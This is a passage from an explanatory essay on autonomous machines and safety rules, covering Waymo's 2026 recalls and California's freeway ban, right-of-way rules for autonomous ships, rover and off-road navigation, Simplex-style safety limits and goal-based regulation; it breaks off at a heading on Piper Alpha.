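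The remedy did not prevent further incidents that autumn. Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None involved a collision or an injury. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 23 million miles in those 40 days, or roughly 2 million miles per incident. Most of that driving was probably on ordinary streets, however, and the rate per freeway mile must have been higher. It may still have been lower than in May, but nobody outside the company can tell without the freeway mileage.

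These mistakes also come in clusters: five cars in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in the Bay Area, and three on 9 November. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake there until somebody at the company notices.

### California bars the cars from freeways

Two of the autumn's incidents led the regulator to step in. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass and the road ahead empties for a crew to clear debris or a crash. The Waymo car tried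 to get past and briefly used the shoulder. An officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 11 November the California DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit that bars its driverless cars from operating or testing on any freeway in the state. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections made since May. It acted under the regulations of April 2026, which allow it to restrict part of a company's operation while leaving the rest of the permit in place. Waymo's cars have continued to operate on California's other streets. In October 2023, three weeks after the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits.

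A ban on freeways is easy to check from the cars' position records, and it protects construction crews even if nobody understands what went wrong in the software. The condition for lifting it is much less definite. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department as requiring "effective corrective actions". Waymo must demonstrate these and show that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. No published number of miles or test runs would satisfy this condition. The department will have to judge the evidence when it arrives, and after the June remedy it has reason to ask for more than a description of new software.

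Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, affecting Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed the ban as firmer than earlier regulation and said the main commercial loss would be access to airports. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in the same report that automated cars remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. A traffic break illustrates his point. Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he met, but he stayed behind because it was clear that he shouldn't overtake a police car that was swerving with its lights on.

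Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy, and the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

### The officer behind the truck

The other recall of 19 November dealt with the crash on 8 May 2026 in which a car lost sight of a police officer. The car had stopped completely at the line on the officer's signal, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, cross traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

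So the car obeyed the signal but kept no lasting record that the instruction still applied. Testers could easily miss this fault, because software that checks only whether an officer is signalling now would pass every test in which the officer remains visible.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Even the first cars therefore got it only after four months, whereas the company had imposed restrictions within a day of the San Antonio flood. Waymo may have needed the time to find the fault and test a correction. Avoiding every intersection with an officer would also have been hard, since police often start directing traffic without notice. No public evidence yet shows whether the update works. The traffic break on Interstate 280 happened the day Waymo finished sending out the update, but it involved a different kind of police instruction, given with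 a moving car on a freeway.

### Different faults behind similar behaviour

The filings and reports describe at least four ways of going wrong:

| What went wrong | Clearest case | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| The car didn't recognise the situation | Ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Detection, or advance information in the map |
| It ranked one concern above a more important one | Clearing the way for a school bus that required it to wait | The order of priorities |
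| It dropped an obligation too early | The hidden police officer | The car's memory of instructions |
| It responded too weakly to a danger it had detected | The flooded lane in San Antonio | The link between a hazard and the action taken |

In both the school-bus cases and the police officer case, the car stops correctly and then drives on too soon, so they look alike to an onlooker. But a better memory wouldn't have helped at the bus, where the signals were still on and the software had given something else priority. An outside body that tested only the cars' behaviour could establish that both were breaches, but not which repair each needed.

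Several cases can't be placed confidently in the table. The Bay Area events of May belong in one or both of its first two rows. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances without saying what they were. The car at the traffic break could have failed to recognise the manoeuvre or treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake. NHTSA opened its school-bus query partly to find out what caused the incidents that followed the remedy.

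Almost none of these problems arose from omissions in the law. The law already required drivers, in plain terms, to wait for school buses, stay out of closed lanes and obey police officers. Another statute repeating these duties would have changed nothing, except perhaps the penalty. The gaps were in the detection, priorities and memory that engineers have to supply for a machine to follow the rules. Even in the flood, the software already had a category for the hazard but responded to it weakly.

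This somewhat weakens the argument that rules fail on open roads because nobody can list every situation. Anyone would list buses, cones, floods and police officers. The difficulty was that each comes in many forms. A closure may be marked by a sign on a ramp, a line of cones or a patrol car weaving across the lanes, and a company whose cars can handle one of these can't assume that they can handle the others.

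### Why the quickest remedies took cars off the road

When Waymo needed to act fast, it usually changed where or when the cars drove. It set weather limits and changed its maps after the flood, and it restricted freeway driving after Phoenix, after the Bay Area events and again in November. In regulatory terms, each of these changes narrowed the operational design domain (ODD).

Closing an area first makes sense because a company can do it within hours, before its engineers have found the fault, and it doesn't depend on the car recognising what it has just failed to recognise. A software correction takes longer, and a hasty one can cause problems elsewhere. The school-bus defect came from an update Waymo had made to better predict what other road users would do.

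But restricting only the affected roads requires knowing where the hazard will be. A company can get a list of closures for planned roadworks, but not for lanes that the highway patrol closes after a crash. For floods it relies on a forecast, which may miss a blocked drain. A restriction that covers the unplanned cases has to be very broad. To avoid closed freeway lanes, Waymo ended up excluding every freeway.

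School buses show the limits of the method. Axios reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving. That would have been easy to enforce with a map and a clock. But buses pick up children all over a city, so a restriction that avoided most of them would have shut down much of the morning service. When the January incident took place at 7:55 am, the cars were still on the road, and the safeguard was a remote agent.

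A restriction also does not improve the software. Waymo's cars left the freeways in May and returned in late June, but by October they were driving into closed lanes again. An interim restriction is still useful because it allows time to develop a proper remedy. But it only becomes clear whether the hazard is gone after the cars return, when any mistake could endanger construction workers.

### Injuries compared with human drivers

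None of these recalls shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. According to Potter, the company claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. A year earlier, when it reported a total of 127 million driverless miles, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates.

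A peer-reviewed study supports claims of about this size. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes per million miles between Waymo's driverless journeys up to the end of January 2025 and human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and its mileage from the company. For human drivers, they used police crash records and state mileage estimates, matched as closely as possible to the same places, road types and vehicle types.

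Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent. The largest reduction was at intersections, where collisions between vehicles that caused an injury fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash.

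The study's authors worked for Waymo, which is an obvious weakness. The crash reports are public, but the mileage comes from the company. Researchers also raise the human crash figure because police never hear about many minor injuries, while Waymo has to report its own. They use a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. With this correction, Waymo has 18 injury crashes for every 100 by human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without it, Waymo would have 18 for every 68, which is still a large reduction of about 74%.

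The comparison may also favor robotaxis because it sets new cars with good brakes against average vehicles and average drivers, who are sometimes drunk. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by staff from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, addresses part of this concern. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers generally. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The injury figure is based on only two claims, where about 26 would be expected for human drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard than either group, but robotaxis also replace drivers who are drunk or distracted.

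NPR mentions outside analyses, by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Raw counts can be very misleading. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. That mostly reflects Waymo's share of the state's robotaxis, and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

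There is much less evidence on deaths and on freeway driving. At the average American death rate, 300 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison. The peer-reviewed study compares driving on surface streets and ends ten months before Waymo opened its freeway service, so it can't show whether the cars are safer than people at 65 mph. People also crash less often per mile on freeways than in cities, so the human crash rate there is harder to beat.

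Even complete crash rates would leave out most of the events in the recalls. The 12 school-bus citations and the 24 construction-zone and closed-lane events injured nobody, so they are not counted in an injury rate. Human drivers break these rules too, as the five other vehicles in Austin did, but nobody has a good figure for how often people drive into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars may do this less often than people do, or much more often.

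Injuries also happen when no rule has clearly been broken. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) near a primary school in Santa Monica braked but hit a child who had run out between vehicles, causing minor injuries. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, which is relevant to whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour. Without a closure sign or stop arm to settle the question, investigators will have to compare the car with a careful driver, who might have hit the child harder or might have been driving more slowly to begin with.

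A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still break plain rules in unusual situations, because those situations make up so little of its mileage. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people over some distance and the fleet injures 180. If mistakes in construction zones added 20 injuries, the total would be 200, still 80% fewer than with human drivers. But nearly all of the 20 additional people injured would be road workers, who stand a few feet from traffic. For them, the fleet might well be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

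## Operating where there is no reliable map

When Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes, the company could take them off the freeways and keep them working elsewhere. A ship in mid-ocean can't be moved to an easier place to operate, and a vehicle crossing a desert may have no road to return to. These machines have to work out what is around them as they travel, so their rules can't depend on a surveyed lane, a stop line or a list of who may be present.

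### Right of way at sea

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (1972), or COLREGs, applies to ships everywhere on the high seas. It has some rules for particular places, such as narrow channels, but its main steering rules depend only on how two ships are placed relative to each other. For ships under power that can see each other, there are three main cases:

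- If one ship is overtaking another, it keeps out of the other's way.
- If two ships meet head-on, both turn right.
- If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its right gives way, and avoids passing in front if it can.

When one ship has to give way, the other, called the stand-on ship, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be.

These rules can be applied without a map, but the treaty doesn't supply the numbers that software needs to apply them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard numerical definition. Some researchers grade a passing distance between 0 and 1 instead of calling it safe or unsafe. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses time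 limits. If an encounter lasts longer than a set time, the give-way ship must make the required turn within a second set period, and the risk of collision must end within twice that second period. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (November 2026) described turning the COLREGs into algorithms as a continuing challenge.

The choice of thresholds can matter a good deal when two ships use different software. *Staying on Spec* (2026) treats a meeting as head-on if the other ship approaches within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and as a crossing if it comes from further to the right. If another developer chooses 6 degrees, a ship using each threshold could meet at 8. The first ship makes half of the avoiding manoeuvre and is programmed to rely on the other for the rest. The second is classified by its own software as the stand-on ship, so it holds its course.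 They pass at about half the distance planned by the first ship's software.

Encounters between two ships running the same software are easier. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a broken rule. In one crossing, the give-way vessel began turning right within two seconds, once the other had picked up speed. It planned to do most of the avoiding and correctly predicted that the other would keep going. The result is encouraging, but with only 20 encounters, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

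### When a third ship arrives

The COLREGs define duties between pairs of ships, and a ship's duties to two others can conflict. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship that must both hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn right for one crossing its path.

In a hypothetical example, a freighter is heading north at 12 knots. A tanker 2 nautical miles north and 2 east of it is heading west at the same speed, so the two will collide in ten minutes. The freighter must give way because the tanker is on its right. It would turn right, but a ferry is overtaking it on that side at 18 knots, and is now 1 nautical mile behind and 0.3 to the right.

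Suppose the freighter's software acts after four minutes, and the other two ships keep going:

| Freighter's action | Closest distance to tanker | Closest distance to ferry | Duty it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | Collision | 560 metres | To give way to the tanker |
| Turn 60 degrees right | 1,600 metres | 300 metres | To hold course for the ferry |
| Halve its speed | 1,000 metres | 560 metres | To hold speed for the ferry |

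Slowing down looks best in the table, which assumes that a ship can change speed at once, but a loaded freighter may take many minutes to lose half its speed. Turning at the start would have left about 800 metres between the freighter and the ferry, which is why good officers act early.

Rule 2 of the COLREGs allows for such cases. Seafarers must consider special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger", and they are responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires. Rule 2 is therefore a standard of conduct inside a set of rules. Under it, the freighter must not hold its course into the tanker, but as Lercher and colleagues note, the rule does not specify which of the other duties to break.

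The ferry also has the tanker on its right, and would pass within about 460 metres of it. It may well turn right too, and if both ships turn at the same moment they stay more than a kilometre apart. The freighter's best action thus depends on the ferry's, and the ferry's on the freighter's. Lercher and colleagues treat this as a game and solve it in four steps:

1. They score each ship on each duty. Full compliance scores zero, and a breach scores below zero in proportion to its size. A ship earns nothing for exceeding a requirement, which leaves its operator free to save fuel once it has complied.
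2. A regulator ranks general concerns, such as avoiding collisions, above others, such as the crossing rule. It can leave some unranked. The software applies this ranking to whichever ships happen to be present, so nobody has to write a separate rule for every combination.
3. The software looks for a set of manoeuvres in which no ship could do better under the ranking by changing its own manoeuvre alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
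4. Operators can add private goals, but only below the legal ones. Lercher and colleagues prove that this can remove some of the lawful solutions but never add an unlawful one.

Tests of the method covered seven encounters, each with two to four vessels. Some solutions still broke rules, but for every breach the method could certify either that a conflicting duty of higher or unranked priority had forced it, or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. Using only public information, the method also identified ships that departed from the legal ranking. The certified reasons improve on a captain's bare statement that circumstances required a departure, because an investigator can check them. However, seven encounters are very few, and the proofs cover only ships that follow the protocol, which a fishing boat with a tired skipper may not do.

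Trials at sea give a better idea of ordinary traffic. In 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a 790-kilometre trial voyage with a crew aboard who could take over at any time. Orca AI, which supplied the ship's lookout system, said the ship navigated itself for 99% of the trip and made 107 manoeuvres to avoid other vessels. The figures don't show how many of those encounters involved conflicting duties.

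In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted an International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Ships. According to Lercher and colleagues, it requires autonomous vessels to comply with the COLREGs. The code is voluntary at first. Under a timetable the IMO's safety committee set in 2025, governments will gather experience with it, then adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that takes effect in January 2032. An earlier IMO review recommended keeping as much of the COLREGs as possible. Autonomous ships will share the sea with crewed ships for decades, so separate steering rules for them would create more conflicts than they solved.

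The COLREGs' give-way and stand-on duties apply only to ships "in sight of one another", which the treaty defines as one being able to observe the other visually. This wording will still need attention because it is unclear whether observing visually includes using an infrared camera in fog. If it does, one ship could be following the rules for clear weather while the other follows the rules for restricted visibility.

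### Judging rough ground

Off-road vehicles rarely have to negotiate right of way. Their main difficulty is deciding which ground will bear them. In 2005 Stanford University's car Stanley won a 132-mile (212 km) desert race in just under seven hours, but the organiser, the US defence research agency DARPA, had given every team a file of coordinates marking the route. Present research tries to do without such a corridor. The usual method has four stages:

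1. Cameras and lidar measure the ground ahead, and the software divides it into patches, often less than half a metre across.
2. A trained network gives each patch a cost, such as how much the vehicle will shake or how likely its wheels are to slip, together with an estimate of how uncertain that cost is.
3. A planner compares many short paths, drives the first part of the best one and then plans again.
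4. Motion sensors record what the ground was really like, and the software uses the difference to correct the network.

The planner needs a way to deal with uncertainty. Suppose a grass track has a cost of 10. A short cut through tall plants costs 4 on 95% of occasions, but on the other 5% it hides a rock and costs 100. The average cost of the short cut is

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8

so a planner that compares averages takes the short cut. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, use a measure called conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 10% of cases, half cost 100 and half cost 4, so the short cut scores 52 and the planner chooses the grass. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the worst cases. A planner that considers only the very worst may never leave the track at all.

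Vehicles that learn as they drive can need far less training data. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that avoids unfamiliar ground and updates its estimates of how hard the ground is to cross as it drives. After seconds of experience, it performed about as well over kilometre-long courses as methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data. *Long Range Navigator* (Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem: vehicles drive into dead ends because they can measure only nearby ground well. It trains a network to pick promising directions from camera images of distant terrain, which reduced how often people had to intervene on both a four-legged robot and a large vehicle.

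DARPA reported that two teams' empty vehicles covered more than 150 miles (240 km) on longer courses in Texas in late 2023, at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). This was impressive over ground with no marked route, but far less than the millions of miles that robotaxis drive each week.

A vehicle can learn that tall grass is harmless by driving through it, but it can't safely learn about cliffs that way. Even after crossing 50 patches of grass without finding a rock, up to about 6% of similar patches could still contain one.

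### Limits on a Mars rover

Nobody can rescue a rover on Mars, and people can't steer one around rocks in real time because radio signals take about 12 minutes to travel the average distance between Earth and Mars. NASA's *Perseverance* builds a three-dimensional model of the ground ahead from pairs of camera images, then ranks possible paths and checks their safety. For each wheel, the software calculates the highest and lowest ground the wheel might touch. It uses these heights to work out the worst possible tilt, strain on the suspension and clearance under the body, and rejects any path that could exceed a fixed limit.

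NASA built the rover to withstand a tilt of 45 degrees without tipping over, but its drivers leave a wide margin by avoiding ground that would tilt it more than 30 degrees. They also mark zones that the rover must not enter.

In *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023), Verma, Maimone and colleagues report that the rover's autonomous navigation system evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres. In December 2025 NASA said that more than 90% of the rover's nearly 40 kilometres of driving had been autonomous. The rover drives itself at a top speed of around 120 metres an hour, which gives it time to examine the ground and makes stopping easy.

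People normally plan the rover's general route by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory instead tried waypoints from an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, which used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. Before sending the resulting commands, engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

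Anthropic said the planners made only minor changes. They adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples more clearly. Two drives are too few to establish how often the model would choose a bad route. The arrangement was cautious, though, because the model could propose a path but couldn't send it.

Tilt limits don't cover every danger on Mars. In 2009 an earlier rover, *Spirit*, was on a modest slope that looked passable when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. NASA never got it out. A limit on wheel slip can stop a rover from digging itself in deeper, but it takes effect only after the wheels are in the sand.

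Keep-out zones have a different weakness, because they depend on the rover's estimate of its position. According to NASA, *Perseverance*'s estimate could drift by more than 30 metres on a long drive, so the rover had to stop early in case it was closer to a hazard than it seemed. In early 2026 NASA introduced software that corrects the estimate by matching the rover's pictures to maps made from orbit. The rover could then safely drive nearer to the same zones.

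### Cars that work out the road for themselves

Tesla and the London company Wayve are trying to drive on public roads without the detailed maps that Waymo uses. Their cars still use ordinary navigation data to choose a route, but their software has to infer from live sensor data where the lanes run and join, which signal applies, who has priority and what other road users will do. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. In a 2022 presentation, its engineers described a network that estimates which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, without first having to identify the object.

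Driving without a detailed map could make it much easier to introduce self-driving cars in a new city. Wayve claimed in 2025 that after training on about 500 hours of American driving data, gathered over eight weeks, its system performed as well in the US as in Britain. But without a map, the car has no record of lines and signals that it can't see.

Permission to drive without a human has come slowly. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there without one. In California, its ride service still had human drivers in early 2026 because it had no permit for driverless cars. Wayve's test cars also had safety drivers. Wayve and Uber have announced plans for a pilot service in London, under a British scheme that allows small services without a safety driver from 2026, before the Automated Vehicles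 Act takes full effect.

Most Tesla owners use a version that a driver must supervise, and regulators have found serious problems with it. The cars that rolled through stop signs before their recall were Teslas. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It upgraded the investigation in March 2026. In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver, until just before impact. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, began with 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

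The visibility crashes among these cases suggest that a car must detect when it can no longer see well enough to drive. That requirement is more basic than having a detailed map, and these cases don't prove that a car needs one. A map wouldn't have shown a pedestrian in the glare, and Waymo's mapped cars have also broken plain traffic rules.

### A trained system inside fixed limits

Engineers in all these settings often have a complicated component, increasingly a trained one, propose what to do, and let a much simpler component overrule it. *SOTER* (2018), which describes a way to program robots like this, gives the Simplex architecture as a prominent example. Simplex pairs an advanced controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a less capable safe controller that engineers can prove correct. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safe controller before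 the advanced one can put the machine in a state from which it can't recover.

The timing of the switch is crucial. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) discusses a rover that must reach a power station before its battery runs out. In a simple version, the rover may go on exploring only if

E ≥ e(D + 2vΔ)

where

- E is the energy left in the battery;
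- e is the most energy the rover uses per metre;
- D is its distance from the power station;
- v is its top speed;
- Δ (the Greek letter delta) is the time until the next check.

The 2 is there because the rover might spend the whole interval driving away from the station and would then have to drive the same distance back.

Suppose the rover is 900 metres from the station with 200 watt-hours left. It uses 0.2 watt-hours per metre, travels at 1 metre per second and makes a check every 30 seconds. It needs 192 watt-hours, so it may continue. At the next check, it could be 930 metres away with 194 watt-hours. The requirement is now 198, so the safe controller takes over and brings it home with 8 watt-hours left. The advanced controller can choose any route between checks, and the guarantee still holds.

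However, the guarantee depends on the figure for energy use. If soft sand doubles that figure to 0.4, the rover stops about 445 metres short of the station, even though the decision module followed its rule exactly.

A safe controller also needs a safe action to fall back on. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project that developed a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands. This is a sensible default because the drone has just flown through that space, although a person or vehicle may have moved into it since. Another project involved an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. Stopping is less useful for this vehicle because a current can carry it into the equipment it is inspecting.

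For cars, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formulas can serve as the simple component, rejecting any manoeuvre that would leave too small a gap. Tesla and Wayve have published few details of any fixed limits in their own software, so outsiders can't easily judge how much protection such limits give.

### The rules that still work

A fixed limit is useful in an open environment if the machine can apply it without knowing the place or naming the object in front of it:

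| Rule | What the machine has to know | Use in an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Never tilt more than 30 degrees | Its own angle and the slope ahead | Good, though it doesn't cover soft ground |
| Keep enough energy to return | Its charge, distance and energy use | Good, if the estimate of energy use is cautious |
| Go slowly enough to stop within the clear distance ahead | Its speed, its brakes and how far it can see | Good, at a cost in speed |
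| Keep a minimum distance from anything solid | Where solid things are | Good, if the sensors detect them |
| Stop at the line on a particular street | A current survey of the street | Poor without a map or a visible line |
| Give way to fishing vessels | What kind of ship is ahead | Only as good as the recognition |

Limits on a machine's own state are the most dependable, because the machine can measure its tilt or battery charge directly. Rules about distance are the next most dependable. Navigation researchers use a "ship domain", an area around a vessel that other objects should stay out of, whether they are tankers, yachts or floating containers. Rule 6 of the COLREGs similarly requires every ship to travel at a speed that lets it stop within an appropriate distance.

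Even these rules are less independent of the kind of hazard than they look. Suppose an off-road vehicle has a lidar 2 metres above the ground, with a quarter of a degree between its beams. It may detect a large boulder 100 metres away. A ditch 1 metre wide is much harder to detect, because from a distance the beams pass over it. The angle between its near and far edges is roughly

(sensor height × ditch width) / distance²

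and this reaches a quarter of a degree only at about 21 metres. If the vehicle takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², it can travel at 95 km/h and still stop for the boulder, but at only 40 km/h for the ditch. A rule about "the clear distance ahead" therefore has to specify clear of what.

Regulators also can't drop every rule about specific objects, because no general limit on speed or distance would make a car wait for a school bus. But a general limit can sometimes prevent harm when a specific rule fails. If the Waymo car that failed to retain a police officer's instruction in May 2026 had moved forward only as fast as visibility allowed, it might have avoided hitting anyone even while violating the instruction.

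### Sifakis's case for combining the two

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, shared the 2007 Turing Award for methods of automatically checking whether a system meets its specification. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he argues that autonomous systems need both trained networks and explicit, model-based reasoning. Networks are good at interpreting images and other messy data, which earlier systems could not handle, but he thinks they are poorly suited to planning when safety is at stake.

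His argument depends on the difference between two kinds of goal. Reaching a destination is a transient goal, which a car can set aside once it arrives, while avoiding collisions is an invariant goal, which it must meet at every moment. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, aims for the best average result, so the system may still break a safety constraint, especially in an unfamiliar situation.

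A model-based planner works through possible futures. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes a planner that separates the actions the machine controls from those it doesn't, and keeps only plans that avoid every bad state whatever the surroundings do. For example, a car approaching a parked van can continue at 30 km/h or slow to 15, and a child may or may not step out. If one of the futures at 30 km/h ends in a collision and neither future at 15 does, the planner must choose to slow down, even if the child is very unlikely to appear.

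This is difficult because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible actions and three possible responses at each step, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible futures after ten steps. Real planners therefore look only a short way ahead or use approximations, which weakens the guarantee.

Sifakis doubts that testing could make up for the lack of a guarantee. He wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, which he considers impossible for present AI components. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recalls, would have to drive day and night for more than seven years to reach that total.

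Testers also cannot save time by trying only the hardest cases. Sifakis cites simulations of four open-source autopilots in which a car that handled a difficult situation could fail in an easier version of it, such as one with fewer vehicles. Driving tests rely on the fact that a person who can merge into heavy traffic can normally merge into light traffic, but the same assumption is unsafe for trained systems.

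He is less convincing about what present systems achieve. He writes that AI agents fail when they face the unpredictability of the physical world, yet Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers. He also blames each car's optimisation algorithm for a case in which a fleet blocked an intersection for hours. His source is an article on the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when, according to Waymo, the cars were mostly waiting for answers from remote staff. Still, he is asking for a guarantee, which a good average record does not provide, and such a record may be weak evidence about rare failures.

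### When the limits rely on the same eyes

The main weakness of the combined design is that the fixed limits usually depend on information from the trained component. A minimum distance of 2 metres protects a pedestrian only if the perception software detects and correctly locates them. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, a mistake about the woman's position was enough to trigger the wrong response.

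In 2018, Sifakis stated openly that the first step of a model-based guarantee assumes flawless sensors and perception, and that a second step deals with departures from this assumption. In the second step, engineers provide a way to detect, isolate and recover from each harmful event. This works for a broken sensor, which usually gives some sign of trouble, but a confident mistake about what or where an object is may give none. Sifakis also accepts that nobody can list all such events for an autonomous system. A US government typology of 37 pre-crash situations covers 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles, but its single entry for "vehicle failure" would need its own detailed analysis.

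*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to traffic as a whole. Traffic rules give each car the right to a certain free space, and if every car drives safely within its own space, the whole system is safe. This lets engineers check one car at a time. But the autopilot relies on its perception function for its picture of the road, so the space it treats as free could contain an undetected cyclist.

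In his 2026 paper, Sifakis proposes checking perception against stored knowledge. If the cameras detect a red light where the map has no junction, or a pedestrian in an impossible position, the car can discard the detection or raise a warning. This should remove some absurd errors, but it requires reliable knowledge of the place, which is scarce in an open environment. The car could also discard a real red light, such as a temporary one at roadworks, because the map has no junction there. Sifakis calls the use of explicit knowledge to make up for weak safety guarantees "a potential avenue, not a proven solution".

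Physical tests can reveal other false assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and added monitors to check them as the arm worked. The monitors detected faults that the developers deliberately introduced. But trials on real equipment showed that some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not allow for the hardware's limits.

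A more direct remedy is to enforce the limits using a separate source of information, such as a radar that measures the distance to solid objects without classifying them. If a trained camera system misses a truck on one approach in 10,000 and the radar misses it on one in 1,000, both would miss it once in 10 million approaches, provided their failures are unrelated. Heavy rain can impair both at once, so the real benefit is smaller.

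Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, suggests that nearby vehicles could pool what they detect. For example, four cars at an intersection may see the same pedestrian from different distances and angles. If they all trust the car with the best view, a mistake by that car misleads them all, but if they vote, cars with a poor view could outvote the one that sees clearly. Saidi leaves open which rule to use and gives no test results.

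Voting also helps much less if the cars make the same mistakes. If three cars each miss a pedestrian 10% of the time, independently, a majority misses the pedestrian only 2.8% of the time. If all three run the same software and fail for the same reason, such as unfamiliar clothing, the majority still misses the pedestrian 10% of the time.

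## How regulators oversee what they cannot list in advance

Regulators cannot write a rule about a problem nobody has noticed, such as every car in a fleet failing to recognise the same unusual jacket. Under goal-based regulation, they can instead set a goal, such as a very low risk to people directing traffic. The manufacturer then has to present a safety case arguing that its cars meet the goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The cars' record on the road shows whether the manufacturer's argument was right.

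### Piper Alpha

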